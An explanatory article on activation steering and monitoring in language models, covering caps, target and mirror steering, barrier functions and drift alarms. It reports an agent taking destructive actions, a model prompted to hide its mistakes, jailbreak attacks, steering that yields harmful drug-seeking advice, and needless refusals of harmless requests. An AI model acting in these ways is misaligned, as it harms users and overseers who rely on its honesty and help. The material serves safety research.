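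Capping may also have side effects that the four ability tests couldn't detect. Requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, so capping might make a model's fiction duller, and none of the tests measures fiction.

Lu and colleagues also tried constant steering, which adds a fixed amount of the axis at a middle layer for every token. This also significantly reduced harmful answers, and usually made the model redirect the request rather than refuse it. When a prompt cast Llama as a violent environmental activist and asked how to disrupt businesses, the steered model suggested boycotts. Refusals rose slightly in some models. In its summary, Anthropic warns that constant steering risks harming a model's abilities, but gives no figures. The warning is plausible, since a constant push of 2 would raise a projection from 7 to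 9 for no benefit, while the cap would leave it at 7.

### Floors and ceilings

The cap in these experiments is a floor, which protects against too little of a good trait. As Lu and colleagues note, replacing min with max in the formula turns it into a ceiling. With τ = 5, a projection of 7 then becomes 5, and one of 3 stays where it is. An operator could use both, with a floor L and a ceiling U, so that a projection p becomes

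min(max(p, L), U)

Their own tests use only floors, which would not stop a model from being too much like the Assistant, for example by giving a grieving user a tidy list of practical steps.

Whether a limit is a floor or a ceiling depends partly on which end of the direction is named. A floor on the Assistant Axis is also a ceiling on the reverse direction, which represents playing someone else. So the experiments show that software can cap a projection without obvious damage, but they don't show that capping a good trait keeps it from becoming excessive.

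For some traits, a ceiling can't help even in principle. The pharmacy's bot, for example, refuses any request with a refusal projection above 4. A ceiling of 5 changes none of its decisions, because projections above 4 stay above 4. With a ceiling of 3.9, the bot refuses nothing, including requests for help forging a prescription. No ceiling makes it answer the harmless requests it now refuses while still refusing the dangerous ones. Real models don't have such a sharp threshold, but they have a similar problem, because a ceiling mostly affects the requests with the highest projections, and many of those are dangerous.

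Capping therefore suits traits that should stay within the same range in nearly every conversation. This is mostly true of being the Assistant but not of refusal, because the right amount of refusal depends on the request.

A ceiling looks more useful as a limit on steering. Suppose ordinary questions have a projection of 2 on the bot's caution vector, questions about overdoses have 4, and the operator adds a push of 1. With a ceiling of 4 applied after the push, the bot becomes more cautious on ordinary questions, which rise to 3, but not on overdose questions, which stay at 4 instead of rising to 5.

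### Moving activations to a target

Besides the method that moves activations to a set target, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* introduces one that mirrors them across a boundary. Both leave an activation alone if its projection p is at or above the boundary m, which a classifier finds between good and bad examples. Below the boundary, they do different things:

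- Steering to a target sets p to μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the good examples' projections.
- Steering to a mirror image sets p to p + 2α(m − p). At α = 1, this puts the activation as far above the boundary as it was below, and a larger α takes it further.

Suppose the boundary is 4 and the good examples have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows where each method would move four activations.

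| Projection before | Fixed push of 2 | Floor of 4 | Floor of 4, ceiling of 8 | Target, α = 2 | Mirror, α = 1 | Mirror, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 25 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 11 |
| 3.9 | 5.9 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Only the ceiling lowers the activation that started at 9. The target and mirror methods work like floors, but they raise low activations past the boundary instead of just up to it. With a large α, the mirror method moves the activations that started furthest below the boundary to the highest positions.

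The table compares these methods with the fixed vector on Llama 3.3 70B, using system prompts that instructed the model to hide its mistakes or dismiss people in distress. Scores are out of 100, and MMLU losses are in percentage points.

| Prompt and steering | Honesty | MMLU lost | Compassion | MMLU lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Bad prompt, fixed vector | 75 | 13 | 78 | 7 |
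| Bad prompt, target | 77 | 16 | 75 | 4 |
| Bad prompt, mirror | 62 | 3 | 71 | 0 |
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | – | 81 | – |

The mirror method did the least damage but also restored the least honesty. The target method caused a large loss of ability in Llama under honesty steering because many activations on ordinary exam questions fell below the boundary, though the questions had nothing to do with lying. The method moved these activations all the way to the target. The mirror method moves an activation just below the boundary only a little, so it did far less harm on the same questions. In Qwen3.6-27B, the target method preserved ability under honesty steering as well.

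Both methods also made the model repeat itself less than the fixed vector did. Besides the ten-turn conversations with a user in distress, the researchers ran five-turn ones in which a user questioned the model about its mistakes. In both settings, the fixed vector caused the most repetition from turn to turn and the mirror method the least. In the conversations about mistakes, the model repeated itself about as much with the mirror method as it did unsteered with an honest prompt. Within single answers, the share of repeated four-token sequences rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn with the fixed compassion vector, but stayed steady with the mirror method.

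Neither method keeps the model within its natural range. The best target for honesty was 36 standard deviations above the average honest response, and the best one for compassion was 24 above. These standard deviations are for averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens do, so the targets are less extreme than they sound, but they are still clearly beyond ordinary levels of the trait. The scoring also couldn't detect excess, because the judge gave its highest marks for "exceptional empathy" and had no category for too much empathy.

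### The strongest push that stays in range

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to keep activations within a natural range. The method collects prompts on which the model shows the desired behaviour without steering, and records the activations. It keeps only the main directions in which these vary and defines a region around their centre that contains 95% of the examples. The region is wider in directions where the examples vary more. For each token, the method solves a quadratic equation to find the largest steering strength α that keeps the steered activation, h + αv, inside the region. If no strength reaches the region, it uses the one that comes closest.

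In the one-dimensional example, the region would run from about 5 to 7, and all four activations would end up at 7. The one that started at 9 would move back because the formula gives a negative α for an activation already past the far edge. Of the methods discussed here, this one comes closest to a tested upper limit. But Vogels and colleagues tested whether steering produces enough of a behaviour, not whether the limit prevents too much of it. Their method also moves nearly every activation to the edge of the region. Each activation might be normal by itself, but an unsteered model's activations wouldn't stay there for a whole answer.

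On open-ended tasks with six models, the method changed behaviour more than a fixed vector at a strength of 1. It scored 0.55 on average and the fixed vector scored 0.32, on a scale where 1 means that steering corrected every answer lacking the behaviour. Its text was slightly less natural, with an average perplexity of 4.7 against 4.3 (higher perplexity means that a language model predicts the text less well). MERA, an earlier method that also varies its strength but has no such region, scored 0.18 with a perplexity of 7.7. Vogels and colleagues had calibrated MERA on a spam-detection task, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

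The region is defined only along the directions that the method keeps, which account for 40% of the variation, so an activation can be unusual in the other 60% and still count as in range.

### Scaling the push to the input

Another approach asks whether an activation needs steering at all. The selective methods for refusal do this for whole requests, while Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, do it for each token. They train a simple classifier at each layer on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones. Its output g, between 0 and 1, estimates how much a token's activation resembles the toxic examples. The software then blends the original activation with the steered one:

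h ← (1 − g) · h + g · T(h)

Here T is any steering method. For a fixed vector v, T(h) is h + λv, where λ is the strength, so the formula reduces to adding gλv to h. A token with g = 0.9 gets nearly the full steering, and one with g = 0.05 gets almost none.

The researchers compared methods at steering strengths that reduced MMLU scores by no more than 3% and raised perplexity by no more than 5%. In Qwen2.5 7B, a fixed vector lowered output toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the classifier lowered it to 9.8%. In Gemma 2 2B, toxicity fell from 18.5% to 4.5% with the vector alone and to 3.5% with both. The classifier also reduced side effects on unrelated text. In one demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man. The model started writing about computer code when steered with the fixed vector, but it continued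 the story when the classifier was added, even at twice the strength.

For the pharmacy's bot, a classifier could detect signs of haste and add caution only then. The classifier would limit how often the bot is steered, and λ would limit the size of each push, but the formula sets no limit on the resulting activation. An operator could add a ceiling. If the classifier can't tell the two kinds of example apart, its output stays around 0.5 and the method becomes a fixed push at half strength, with the usual side effects.

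### Guarantees that activations stay in a region

Control engineers use barrier functions to keep robots and other machines away from dangerous states. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, apply the idea to activations. They train a small neural network b to give positive values to activations from harmless answers and negative values to those from harmful ones. Because the network isn't restricted to a single direction, the boundary between the two can curve. While the model writes, the software makes the smallest change that satisfies

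∇b · u + αb ≥ 0

where u is the change in the activation from one token to the next and ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest. If b = −2 and α = 0.01, for example, b must rise by at least 0.02 at the next step. In theory, the shortfall then halves about every 69 tokens.

Tran and colleagues proved that, under this rule, activations inside the region stay there and those outside return to it. The theorem assumes that activations change smoothly over each step. It applies only to the region the network has learned, and they state that it guarantees nothing about the text unless that region matches what is actually safe.

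The results for Qwen2 1.5B show why this condition matters. The first column gives the success rate of attacks designed to get past the defence.

| α | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

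At α = 0.01, the setting that Tran and colleagues recommend, the model resisted more attacks and refused only slightly more harmless requests. Enforcing the region more strictly caused both excess and breakdown. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because needless refusals are harmless by the network's standard, so they can lie well inside the region. The model's GSM8K score fell by about half even at the weakest settings. Several other steering methods in the comparison had almost the same drop, so the cause may be how the researchers ran the steered model. The other three models' GSM8K scores changed by at most two points at the recommended setting.

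A barrier like this allows an activation to sit right next to the boundary, where a small error could take it across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, require a minimum distance as well. If s is the distance between a toxicity score and its limit, and ε is the required margin, they define a penalty

V = log(s / (s − ε))

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.22 at s = 0.5, 2.4 at s = 0.11 and 4.6 at s = 0.101, and grows without limit as s approaches 0.1. A rule that keeps V finite therefore keeps s above the margin. Singh and colleagues proved that, from suitable starting points, s never falls below the lower of its starting value and a chosen target. The proof covers an idealised transformer in which activations change continuously from layer to layer and software can alter the first token without restriction. It does not cover the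 random choice of words, and Singh and colleagues say they make no claim about deployed models.

In their analysis, the guaranteed margin shrinks from ε to ε − η if the software's score can be off by up to η. The same reasoning applies to an operator who has measured a safe range. If a bot is safe up to a caution score of 61 but the scores can be off by 3 points, the operator should aim for no more than 58.

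### When the natural range contains bad behaviour

Keeping activations in their normal range mainly protects against breakdown and may do little about the other harms. In one example, Vogels and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B toward answering requests it would normally refuse, and asked it what symptoms to describe to a doctor to get amphetamines for recreational use. With MERA, the model produced broken fragments that repeated the word "here". With the method that stayed in range, it produced a fluent list of symptoms, so preventing breakdown made the harmful request succeed.

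The Assistant Axis has a similar weakness. Lu and colleagues found that models playing an angel and models playing a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, so a limit on the projection treats them alike, even though the demon gave harmful answers more often. Unsteered models can also misbehave at positions that are common for them, as when positive emotions were strong before a coding agent took destructive actions. A limit set at a percentile therefore can't replace one based on tests of behaviour.

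Correcting a trait to the right level can still have side effects. A correction along the trait vector also changes the refusal projection unless the two directions are orthogonal. If the caution and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of −0.3, raising the caution projection from 1 to a floor of 4 lowers the refusal projection by 0.9. A floor acts on fewer tokens than a fixed push does, so its average side effect should be smaller. But the corrections are largest where the bot is least cautious, and those may be the conversations in which it most needs its other safeguards. A test that averages over all conversations could easily miss a weakened safeguard in those conversations.

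### Monitoring extreme activations

Software can also measure projections without changing them, which leaves the model's output unaffected. Lu and colleagues suggest using the Assistant Axis this way in deployed models, as a warning that a model is drifting out of character. Measuring takes very little computation. Even the target and mirror methods, which take the same measurement and then act on it, didn't noticeably slow down Llama 3.3 70B.

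A single projection is a fairly weak warning of harm, though. Correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 mean a model's position on the axis explains only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. An alarm based on that position would go off for harmless personas such as an angel, and would miss some harmful answers given in the Assistant's voice.

The alarm should also run on every turn. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous response. A model can therefore leave its range quickly and come back just as quickly. In one conversation, Qwen agreed to play a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice for several turns. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it returned to the Assistant's range and then refused a request about fake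 passports in half of the reruns.

Checking each token separately would cause too many false alarms. If one token in 1,000 set off the alarm in normal use, and tokens were independent, about 39% of normal 500-token answers would set it off at least once. Averaging the projection over each answer, as Lu and colleagues do, avoids most of these false alarms, but it can hide a brief spike just before a risky command. An agent may need an average for each answer and a separate check before any action it can't undo.

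If the software also caps activations, the monitor should read the projection before the cap changes it, because afterwards it will always look normal. The size of the correction is also worth recording, because an occasional addition of 0.1 by a floor is expected, while adding 3 to every token indicates a problem the operator needs to know about.

An alarm can also respond to excess in ways a ceiling can't. When the pharmacy bot's caution is unusually high and it has just refused a request, the software could pass the conversation to a pharmacist, who can tell a worried parent from someone planning harm. When caution is unusually low and the bot is about to change an order, the software could ask the customer to confirm first.
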